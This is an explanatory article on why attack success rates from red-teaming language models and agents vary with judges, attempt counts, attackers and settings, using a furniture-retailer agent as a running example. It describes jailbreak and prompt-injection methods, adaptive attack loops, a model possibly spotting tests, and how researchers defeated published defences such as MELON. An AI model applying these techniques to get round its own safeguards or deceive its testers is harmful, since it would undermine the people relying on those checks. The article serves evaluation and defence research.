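# The measurement problem in adversarial AI evaluation: how testing changes the system under test and the threat being measured

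## What adversarial tests of AI systems measure

Adversarial testing means attacking an AI system on purpose to learn how it fails. It is usually called red teaming, after a practice that began in US military simulations of the Soviet threat in the 1960s. The practice then spread to computer security, airport security and eventually AI, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often by adversarial methods. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which produce text in reply to text, and products built on them. Some of those products are agents, which can also take actions such as searching a database, sending an email or issuing a refund.

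Results of adversarial tests are usually made public as an attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that succeeded. A company might report a rate of 4 percent for its new model, compared with 11 percent for the old one. The rate depends on who attacked, how often, under what conditions and who judged whether the attacks succeeded, as well as on the model itself. Running the test can also change both the model and the attackers it will later face.

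### The basic terms

Suppose a furniture retailer plans to put an AI customer-service agent on its website. The agent answers questions, reads product pages and reviews, and looks up orders. It also has the staff discount code, because staff shop through the same chat, and its developer has trained it not to give the code to customers.

A **jailbreak** is a user input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a customer asks the agent to play a generous shopkeeper in a comedy sketch, and the agent, in character, hands over the code. NIST's catalogue lists many such techniques, including role-play, encoding the request, and translating it into a less common language.

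In a **prompt injection**, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, plants an instruction in material the model reads. For example, a rival shop might post a review of a lamp that tells any AI assistant to recommend the rival's lamp instead. When a customer asks about the lamp, the assistant reads the review and gives bad advice. The attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection because it also uses "prompt injection" for instructions that a user types in directly.

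A **threat model** describes what attackers want, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. One attacker might be a bored customer with a chat window and an hour to spare. Another might be a reseller who wants working codes in bulk and has a script, a hundred accounts and several weeks. NIST classifies attackers' access by what they control (queries to the model, documents it will read, its training data, its internal parameters) and their knowledge on a scale from full to almost none. The agent may withstand the customer but not the reseller, so calling it secure means little without specifying the attacker.

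The retailer's testers start with a **fixed attack set**, a list of attacks written before the test and not changed in response to the agent. The set has 200 messages, covering ten goals, such as getting the staff code or a stranger's delivery address, in twenty wordings each. An **adaptive attacker** would read each refusal and try something else. This attacker can be a person or a program. NIST describes set-ups in which one model attacks another and a third scores the replies, without human involvement. Fixed sets make results easier to compare, but, as *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a red team should also discover new failures.

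The **judge** is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. The agent might give the comedy-sketch customer a made-up code, PRETTYPLEASE, that the till rejects. A rule that treats every reply without a refusal as a successful attack would count this one, but a judge who tried the code at the till would not. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case, in which a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A keyword check scores this as a successful attack, though a human reader may see no plausible harm in it.

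**Elicitation** is the effort testers put into getting a model to show a behaviour or ability it has. For example, one tester might ask a model to plan a delivery route, get nonsense and record that it cannot do the task. Another might give the same model a map and a second try, and find that it can plan the route.

The term **attack success rate** is used for two different figures. If 8 of the retailer's 200 messages work, the rate is 4 percent of attacks. If those 8 messages fall under three of the ten goals, the rate is also 30 percent of attack goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name suggests a share of attacks, while published rates reflect the share of goals met.

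### From finding failures to comparing rates

Early red teaming of language models mainly aimed to find harmful outputs and fix them before release. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one model to write test cases for another, a chatbot, because hiring enough human testers cost too much. The tests turned up offensive remarks about groups of people, leaked training data, and real phone numbers that the chatbot gave out as its own. Almost immediately, researchers also began using red teaming to compare models. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), people attacked models of several sizes, with different safety measures, and rated the success of their own attacks, so that the researchers could see whether size made a model easier to break.

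*HarmBench* (2024) turned the comparison into a standard procedure with a formula:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here x₁ to x_N are the test cases, y is the behaviour they try to elicit, and f(xᵢ) is the model's reply to case i. The classifier c returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, so the formula gives the fraction of cases that elicit the behaviour. For efficiency, HarmBench also assumes that a model always gives the same reply to the same input, so one run per case is enough. Products often reply with some randomness, and a message that does not elicit the behaviour the first time can do so when sent again. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found such intermittent failures in models that looked satisfactory on benchmark-style tests.

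The attack success rate has since become the normal way to report results. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 used it. In an early objection, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argued that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. Their later paper allows a comparison when the two rates estimate comparable quantities (their "estimands") and measure them validly.

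Examples of failure are no longer enough, partly because they have become too easy to find. *Attack Atlas* (2024) reports that practitioners already expect some attack to succeed, and that they object that academic red teaming often stops at the first one that does. NIST also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. When nearly every model can fail for somebody, showing that a model can fail no longer distinguishes a good one from a bad one, so buyers and regulators want to know how easily and how often it fails.

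### What one failure proves

A single failure is useful even without a failure rate, because it shows that the system can do the unwanted thing. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof". The evidence is much stronger if testers can trigger the failure again in independent trials, which makes a logging mistake or a misread reply a less likely explanation.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a failure found in testing should change a reader's beliefs, and the answer depends heavily on the question. One question is whether the model can produce the output at all. If the procedure reports a false failure with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by 1/ε, or by 100 if ε is 0.01. Another question is how common the failure is. One harmful reply in 520 prompts multiplies the odds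 that the rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by only about 1.5.

In practice, finding a single failure is often even weaker evidence of how frequently it occurs, because testers go looking for it. Suppose a tester spends an afternoon on the furniture agent and gets the staff code on the fortieth try. The retailer now knows that the code can leak, but one in forty is not an estimate of how often ordinary customers will get it, because the tester chose each message for its chance of working and stopped at the first success. The result is consistent with a leak every week or one every ten years.

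A test that finds a vulnerability shows that it exists, but a test that finds none is less conclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly if the red team had limited access or resources.

### The number can move while the model stays the same

One half of the measurement problem arises even when the model stays the same. Kaur argues that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way of sampling. Changing any of those four will change the rate.

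The retailer, whose fixed list produced a success rate of 4 percent of attacks, now hires an adaptive tester and leaves the agent unchanged. The tester spends an hour on each of the ten goals and reaches seven, a success rate of 70 percent of goals, compared with 30 percent for the fixed list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools as factors that can significantly change the outcome. NIST adds that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could do.

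The number of attempts matters just as much. If a message works 4 percent of the time and is sent 25 times, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64 percent, assuming the tries are independent. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this effect on Llama 2 7B Chat. An earlier study had sent the model 160 supposedly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and reported that 31 percent succeeded on a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues, also using no jailbreak, drew 50 replies to each request at a high randomness setting and counted a request as a success if any reply succeeded. Their success rate was 83 percent. Their judge and settings differed from the earlier study's, so the extra attempts may not account for the whole gap.

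The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Suppose five of the retailer's eight successes were invented codes like PRETTYPLEASE. A judge who tries the codes at the till would reject those five, leaving three successes in 200, or 1.5 percent. Wan and colleagues compared several automated judges on the same 520 real replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One judge counted 1.9 percent as successful attacks and another counted 7.7 percent. A single human annotator, working from written criteria, counted 5.0 percent, and Wan and colleagues treat those labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

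Finally, the retailer had tested the agent in a bare chat window. With the order database and the reviews connected, as they will be after release, the same 200 messages produce 14 successes, or 7 percent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that results from one format don't predict the size of the gap. So the retailer cannot apply a standard correction to the chat-window figure.

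Each of these figures for the agent is correct, but they measure different things. The retailer therefore can't conclude that its agent is safer than a competitor's just because its figure is 1.5 percent and the competitor's is 7 percent.

### Testing changes the model and the threat

The other half of the problem is that the test changes what it measures. This can happen through the model, the developer or the attackers.

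All the retailer's test messages come from accounts named "Test Customer", with the order number 00000. If the agent is more careful with such accounts, the test will make it look more careful than it is with real customers. A model's ability to spot a test depends a good deal on the test. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, could distinguish simulated research-sabotage scenarios from real deployment data when prompted to. They did little better than chance when the test transcripts showed ordinary coding tasks. This ability to tell a test from real use, called evaluation awareness, does not by itself show that a model behaves differently when tested.

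After the first round, in which 4 percent of the messages worked, the developer trains the agent to refuse all 200, and the retest gives 0 percent. The retailer then writes 200 new messages with the same ten goals, and seven of them (3.5 percent) work, so the weakness has hardly changed. The developer did nothing wrong, since the purpose of a red team is to find problems to fix. Kaur describes the risk as a model that has learned to refuse particular formulations without learning to avoid the harm behind them, and points to published attacks that succeed by rephrasing a request in the past tense or in another language. If only one new message had worked, the retailer would have had decent evidence of a real repair, but the result on the old list would have been the same 0 percent.

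Attackers also learn from the agent's refusals. Once the comedy sketch stops working, resellers start planting instructions in product reviews. In the retailer's logs, role-play leaks fall to zero while leaks through reviews begin, a pattern called displacement. The pre-release score may have been accurate when it was measured, but the threat has since changed. NIST observes that new defences often appear very powerful but quickly prove weak against attacks their designers had not foreseen.

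### Goodhart's law

People often group all of this under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy. Put simply, a measure tends to stop measuring well once it is used as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the law into four mechanisms, of which the causal and adversarial variants matter most here. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the causal variant as one in which intervening on the measure may fail to affect the goal, and the adversarial variant as one in which adversaries game the chosen measure.

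The developer who trains on the 200 messages is the textbook case of a score becoming the target. The training changed the score but little else.

Goodhart's law only sometimes applies to the model's reaction to a test. It applies if training rewarded good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests, because pressure on the score then helped to produce the agent's special caution. But an agent could treat "Test Customer" differently for some unrelated reason, even if nobody had ever used the score.

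Whether an attacker's response is the adversarial variant depends on what the attacker exploits. Suppose the retailer blocks every message that contains the words "discount code", using those words as a stand-in for bad intent. A reseller who asks for "the staff number" instead is gaming the stand-in, which is the adversarial variant. A reseller who moves to product reviews because chat no longer works is only looking for another way in, not gaming a measure.

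The law does not cover the first half of the problem, because a stricter judge or more testing time changes the rate even when nobody is trying to improve it. The retailer can sensibly guard against training to the test by keeping a second set of messages hidden from its developer. But the percentage will still vary with the judge, and the hidden messages will still come from an account named "Test Customer" unless somebody changes that.

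## Defining the success rate: attempts, targets and conditions

Tests of the furniture retailer's agent have produced five success rates between 1.5 and 70 percent, although the agent itself did not change. Before the retailer compares any of them with a competitor's, it has to say what each one estimates. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a measurement estimates an **estimand**, and Chouldechova and colleagues base their account of red-teaming comparisons on this idea.

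Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40 percent on the standard treatment. Doctors care about these figures because they estimate survival among future patients, and the figures are comparable because both measure three-year survival. If the researchers had measured two-year survival for the new drug and three-year survival for the standard treatment, nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part. They argue that red-teaming studies commonly make mismatched comparisons like this.

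### What a success rate estimates

Their framework defines the estimand by success criteria, a distribution of goals, and conditions. The success criteria specify which replies count as failures of the system, such as giving a customer a discount code that the till accepts. The definition assumes that an ideal expert applies these criteria, whom the judge in a real test only approximates. The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how often they want it. The retailer's ten goals are a sample from that distribution, perhaps a poor one. The conditions cover everything else that affects the result, including the attacker's knowledge and resources, the model's settings, and whether the attacker developed the attacks on this model or another.

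The tester must also choose how to combine several attempts at the same goal. For a goal g drawn from the distribution, two common choices are:

α₁ = P(a single reply to g meets the criteria)

αₖ = P(at least one of k replies to g meets the criteria)

Papers use "attack success rate" for estimates of both. More specific labels can also be ambiguous. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one of several attacks works, and others use it for the success rate of the single best attack across all goals.

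The framework defines more precisely Chouldechova and colleagues' two conditions for comparing rates: comparable estimands and valid measurement. Two estimands are comparable if knowing both exactly would support the intended claim, which they call conceptual coherence.

Validity can fail because of the judge, whose errors may differ from model to model, or because some of the goals aren't clearly harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote the 160 supposedly harmful requests that Llama 2 7B Chat answered in the earlier example. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, and ten were about political activities. They concluded from the answers to those ten that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially easy to break in that category. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.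 An attack could therefore have a 100 percent success rate on these ten requests while producing only one clear violation.

Even a list of truly harmful requests may not support comparisons between categories. If the requests about crime are crude and those about hate speech are subtle, a gap between their success rates may reflect only a difference in difficulty. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests were representative samples of what real users ask.

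Using the same procedure on both systems does not guarantee a valid comparison either, as the retailer's retest with its old messages showed. Sometimes a valid comparison needs different procedures, as when testers measure toxic speech in English and in French.

Kaur points out that although the framework can show that a comparison is unsound, it does not quantify how much evidence is missing or establish when more data would supply it.

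### 392 samples against one

The paper's main case compares two ways of jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation and reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a leading alternative.

The rival method searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added after a request. Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps on each request and then drew one reply. Generation Exploitation instead varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Huang and colleagues drew eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge decided whether it succeeded.

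The 0.89 is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 replies succeeds, and the 0.31 is the share for which a single reply does. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would take 392 of the 500 strings the rival method produced along the way and count a request as broken if any of them worked. Without a comparison like that, the two figures don't show which method is better.

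The size of the distortion follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1 percent, this gives 9.6 percent for 10 attempts, 63 percent for 100 and 98 percent for 392. A model that refuses a request 99 times out of 100 will therefore almost certainly count as broken on that request after 392 attempts, even if the attack doesn't improve.

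Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the extra tries. They used the same 100 requests but drew 49 replies at every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting and moved only at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success among 49 replies, however, rose as the temperature went up. (On the smaller 7B model the single-reply rate rose more noticeably too.)

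The success rate over many tries can rise while the single-reply rate stays flat, because the two depend differently on how success is spread across requests. Suppose 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do. The success rate is 20 percent whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If instead every request succeeds a fifth of the time, the single-reply rate is still 20 percent, but nearly every request will succeed at least once in 49 tries. Raising the temperature moved the model closer to the second case. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but fewer had a practically zero chance of success.

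The same effect makes elaborate jailbreaks look better than they are. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times and got a success rate of 83 percent. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on that model with about 50 tries each. The best method scored 88 percent, and most of the others scored below 60 percent. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. A new method that counts any success among k tries should at least beat k plain repetitions of the request, which Chouldechova and colleagues recommend as a baseline.

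The any-of-k rate is still a reasonable measure for an attacker who can try k times, can recognise a success and doesn't get banned along the way. A reseller with a script and a hundred accounts fits this description quite well. It fits less well for a customer who may manage thirty messages in an hour, or for someone who plants an instruction in a product review and may never find out whether it worked.

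### When some targets are harder than others

The formula applies to a single target with a fixed chance of success. Testers usually want a rate across many targets. Putting the average chance into the formula overstates this rate whenever the targets differ, because early attempts break the easy targets and leave the hard ones for later attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data on repeated jailbreak attempts against several leading models with 159 requests from HarmBench. For each individual request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires. The average success rate across requests approached 100% much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts. The researchers traced this to a minority of requests with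 a tiny chance of success on each try. Llama 3 8B was the exception and had no such minority. Every request eventually worked on it, and its average success rate rose faster.

Prompt-injection figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same pattern. When Anthropic released the model in November 2025, it published a chart of attack success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, gives the values as 4.7, 33.6 and 63.0 percent. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success against every target, the rates would have been 38 percent at 10 attempts and 99 percent at 100. Some targets must therefore have been much harder than others, at least for the attacks in this test.

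The three published figures are not enough to determine how difficulty varied across targets. The table below compares them with the simple formula and with two hypothetical mixtures of easy and hard targets.

| Attempts | Reported | All targets at 4.7% per try | 63% of targets at 7.5% per try, the rest unbreakable | 59% of targets at 7.9% per try, the rest at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
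| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.5% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| 1,000 | no figure | 100.0% | 63.0% | 84.9% |

Both mixtures fit the published figures to within a percentage point. But under the first, more than a third of the targets will never be broken, while under the second, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually break most of those. A company worried about an attacker with 1,000 attempts would need to know which mixture is closer to the truth.

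Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to estimate it. They assume that the per-attempt chances across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the results of a small test. For large numbers of attempts this leads to a simple rule:

U(N) ≈ U(n) × (n/N)^α

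Here U(n) is the share of requests for which none of the first n attempts succeeds, N is the larger number of attempts we want to predict for, and α comes from the fitted distribution. A small α means many requests have a near-zero chance of success per attempt, so U(n) shrinks slowly as n grows. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, across twelve combinations of attacker, model and judge. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average.

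The obvious alternative is to estimate each request's chance of success from its own 100 attempts, apply the formula to each request, and average the results. This method was off by 12.04 points, mainly because it assigns a zero chance to requests that had no successes in the small test. A request that succeeds on average once in 500 tries has an 82 percent chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but an 86 percent chance of at least one in 1,000.

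For Opus 4.5, the change in success rate between 10 and 100 attempts implies an α of about 0.25, which would put the rate at 1,000 attempts near 79 percent. This is a rough guess from two data points. Feng and colleagues also warn that a fitted distribution applies only to one set of requests and one combination of attacker, model and judge.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger, so calling one attack "more effective" means little without stating that number. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one that randomly alters letters and capitals and one that uses a model trained to write adversarial endings for requests. The trained model did better on a single attempt, but the random alterations had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random alterations had succeeded on 93 percent of requests, compared with 75 percent for the trained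 model.

### Which test produced the number

People have attributed the Opus 4.5 figures to several different tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, made up of attacks that had already worked on several models. So 4.7 percent is the success rate of a strong, pre-selected attack, and an ordinary attempt would probably succeed less often.

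Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 contains two charts from this benchmark, one covering only indirect prompt injection and the other adding jailbreaks and direct attacks by the user. The 63.0 percent almost certainly comes from the combined chart, because Anthropic later corrected some grading errors and reported a rate of 16.5 percent after 100 attempts for indirect injection alone. The 63.0 percent is therefore the wrong figure for the risk from a malicious web page. In Anthropic's coding tests, between 0.3 and 0.7 percent of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, and the attacker reached between 10 and 17.5 percent of its goals within 200 attempts, so VentureBeat appears to have been wrong to place the same series in "coding environments".

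Another common confusion is between the **attempt-level rate**, the share of single attempts that succeed, and the **scenario-level rate**, the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports both for a browser test with ten attacks on each of 389 scenarios. When Opus 4.5 used extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting, the attempt-level rate was 6.4 percent and the scenario-level rate was 18.8 percent. If every attempt had independently had a 6.4 percent chance of success, the scenario-level rate would have been about 48 percent, so here too the successes were concentrated in the scenarios that were easier to attack.

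The success criteria also matter. Gray Swan ran a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the 13. The same model's rate on the benchmark was 4.7 percent, about nine times as high, but the attackers, scenarios and criteria were all different, so the lower rate in the contest isn't evidence that the model improved.

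### The same model under different conditions

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, show how much the conditions can matter. The attacks came from Shade, an automated adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan. The model wrote code in one setting and operated a computer through a graphical interface in the other. The table gives the results with extended thinking. The rates for 200 attempts are the shares of goals that the attacker reached at least once.

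| Setting | Attacker | Safeguards | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade | none | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Graphical interface | original Shade | none | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Graphical interface | stronger Shade | none | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface | stronger Shade | added | 9.7% | 57.1% |

Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker for the graphical tests because the original one had already scored 0 percent against Opus 4.5. The second and third rows show that changing the attacker raised the rate from 0 to 78.6 percent with the interface unchanged. VentureBeat compared the 78.6 percent with the coding result and described them as the same attack in two places, even though the graphical tests used the stronger attacker. The graphical interface may still be riskier than the coding setting, but this comparison can't show by how much.

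The ranking of models also depends on the number of attempts. When the stronger attacker faced the models without safeguards, 28.0 percent of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 17.8 percent against Opus 4.6. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent for both. A customer therefore has much less reason to upgrade if they expect persistent attackers rather than casual ones. All the 200-attempt figures for the graphical interface are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 goals. If so, a single goal would move the rate by about seven points.

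The same setting can raise the success rate in one test and lower it in another. Extended thinking slightly lowered Opus 4.6's rates in the graphical tests, but on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections it raised the rate at 100 attempts from 14.8 to 21.7 percent. Anthropic could not explain the increase. A success rate is therefore not fully defined unless the report states the thinking mode.

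These figures predate Claude Opus 5, whose largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports, were in resisting prompt injection. But in mid-2026, buyers still could not directly compare Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on prompt injection. VentureBeat found that Anthropic published attack success rates for several numbers of attempts in four settings, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks in one setting, and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3.x.

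### Stating the quantity before the test

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the quantity first, because it is often impossible to correct a mismatch afterwards. They had to run their own experiments since the existing logs did not contain enough detail. A tester can avoid most of the trouble by writing down the answers to these questions before the first attack:

1. What claim will the number support? "The new version is safer than the old one against resellers" needs a different test from "the agent can leak the code".
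2. What counts as success? The definition should be clear enough for two people to apply it to the same reply, and should say whether an attack must also stay hidden from the user.
3. Where do the goals come from, and whose goals do they represent? Check that achieving each one would really be harmful.
4. Who is the attacker? State what the attacker knows, what the attacker can reach, and whether the attacks may change in response to the system.
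5. How many attempts does the attacker get at each goal? Say whether the attacker sees the replies, and whether failed attempts carry a cost, such as a blocked account.
6. What exactly is under test? Record the model version, the settings, the thinking mode, the connected tools and the safeguards.
7. What is the denominator? It could be all attempts, only those attacks the model actually encountered, or goals. If it is goals, say whether one success is enough.
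8. What would make another system's rate comparable? List the answers above that have to match.
9. What will the log contain? A record of every attempt, with its goal, settings and outcome, lets others calculate a different rate later.

The retailer's definition might read: "We estimate the share of goals, drawn from last year's fraud cases, that a reseller with a hundred accounts achieves at least once in 500 chat messages. The reseller sees every reply and may change tactics. A goal counts as achieved when the till accepts the code or the delivery address is real. We test the release version of the agent, with the order database, product reviews and all safeguards switched on."

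## Choosing the attacker: fixed attacks, adaptive search and human testers

The retailer can't hire the reseller it has defined as its attacker, so it needs a stand-in: a list of old attacks, a search program, a model trained to attack, or a group of paid testers. If the stand-in is less effective than the reseller would be, the measured success rate will be too low, and the retailer may not notice.

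### The loop behind adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes messages, scores the result of each, selects the most promising and updates its approach before the next round.

A program trying to get the retailer's staff code might start by writing eight messages. The agent flatly refuses seven of them but answers the eighth by confirming that a staff code exists and explaining why it can't share it. The program scores the flat refusals 1 out of 10 and this reply 4, then writes eight variations on the eighth message. If it scored only success or failure, it could not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and its search would be little better than guessing.

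### What each attacker can find and what it costs

Fixed sets are the easiest to run. The retailer can rerun its 200 messages in minutes whenever the agent changes, and other testers can reproduce the result. Some sets are very large, such as the pool of 194,331 crowdsourced attacks behind the benchmark in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025). But a fixed set shows only whether known attacks still work. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a simulated environment with 97 tasks and 629 security tests, partly so that researchers could develop adaptive attacks in it. Several developers of defences have instead relied on the attacks that came with it, and Nasr and colleagues note that the defences quickly beat those attacks.

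Generic search programs react to the model's replies but don't take into account how its defences work. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, for example, optimises a string of 20 tokens (word fragments) to add after a request. It needs access to the model's internals and uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. Other programs need only the replies, and use a model to rewrite the request after each refusal. Generic programs can miss many weaknesses. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source generic program against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its safeguards on. It succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while their own attacker succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. They also cite *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) as evidence that gradient-based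 methods work less well on larger and newer models.

A search tuned to a defence starts from a description of how that defence works. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, proposes a test protocol in which the attacker knows the defence's policy. Preparing such an attack takes expert time, but the attack can succeed more often. A defence called MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to a planted instruction. Nasr and colleagues' search program beat MELON 76 percent of the time without a description of this method. When they gave the program one, it found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

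Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself by rewarding it for messages that work. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker 32 sessions of five tries on each test case. OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, on a far larger scale and used it to harden GPT-5.6. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red reads each response, drops the attacks that fail and builds on those that succeed. Such an attacker is expensive to train, and its training limits what it finds. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's attacker has had less practice with images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks for prohibited content. Kurakin and colleagues add that attackers trained this way tend to produce attacks that resemble one another.

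Human testers can use creativity and knowledge of the context, and can notice opportunities that nobody thought to score. They are also slow and expensive. Their skills vary widely, so an average over everyone who enters an open contest may mostly reflect the beginners.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and those attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

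| Type of defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds wording that stresses the user's task or discourages harmful replies | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | Uses a second model to screen for attacks | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
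| Secret knowledge | Looks for tampering with a check that the attacker can't see | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel above 80% |

The filtering figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Data Sentinel figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task.

The most striking results were for Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks on these two defenses succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while the search program succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. But the results depended on the underlying model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28 percent of the time against Spotlighting and 21 percent against Prompt Sandwiching. With GPT-5 Mini, the search reached only 47 percent and 69 percent, respectively. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5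 Mini too, but they did not test this.

A fixed set can also be useless for judging a defence, as it was with GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack scored 0 percent against the model with every defence and with none, while the search program broke the undefended model 75 percent of the time. A developer who added any of these defences and ran only the fixed attack would have reported a perfect score that had nothing to do with the defence.

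For the human test, more than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes. The contestants and the search program both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the program succeeded on 69 percent with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favors the people because it sets hundreds of them against a single run of a program. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the program.

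Nasr and colleagues caution that their percentages cannot rank the defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence can be broken, not how many resources that takes. The study is not evidence that every kind of defence fails. It excluded defences in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most scenarios.

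*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar divide in more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but an ordinary program that checked replies before delivery prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. The retailer could block any reply that contains the staff code, though this wouldn't stop the agent from recommending a rival's lamp.

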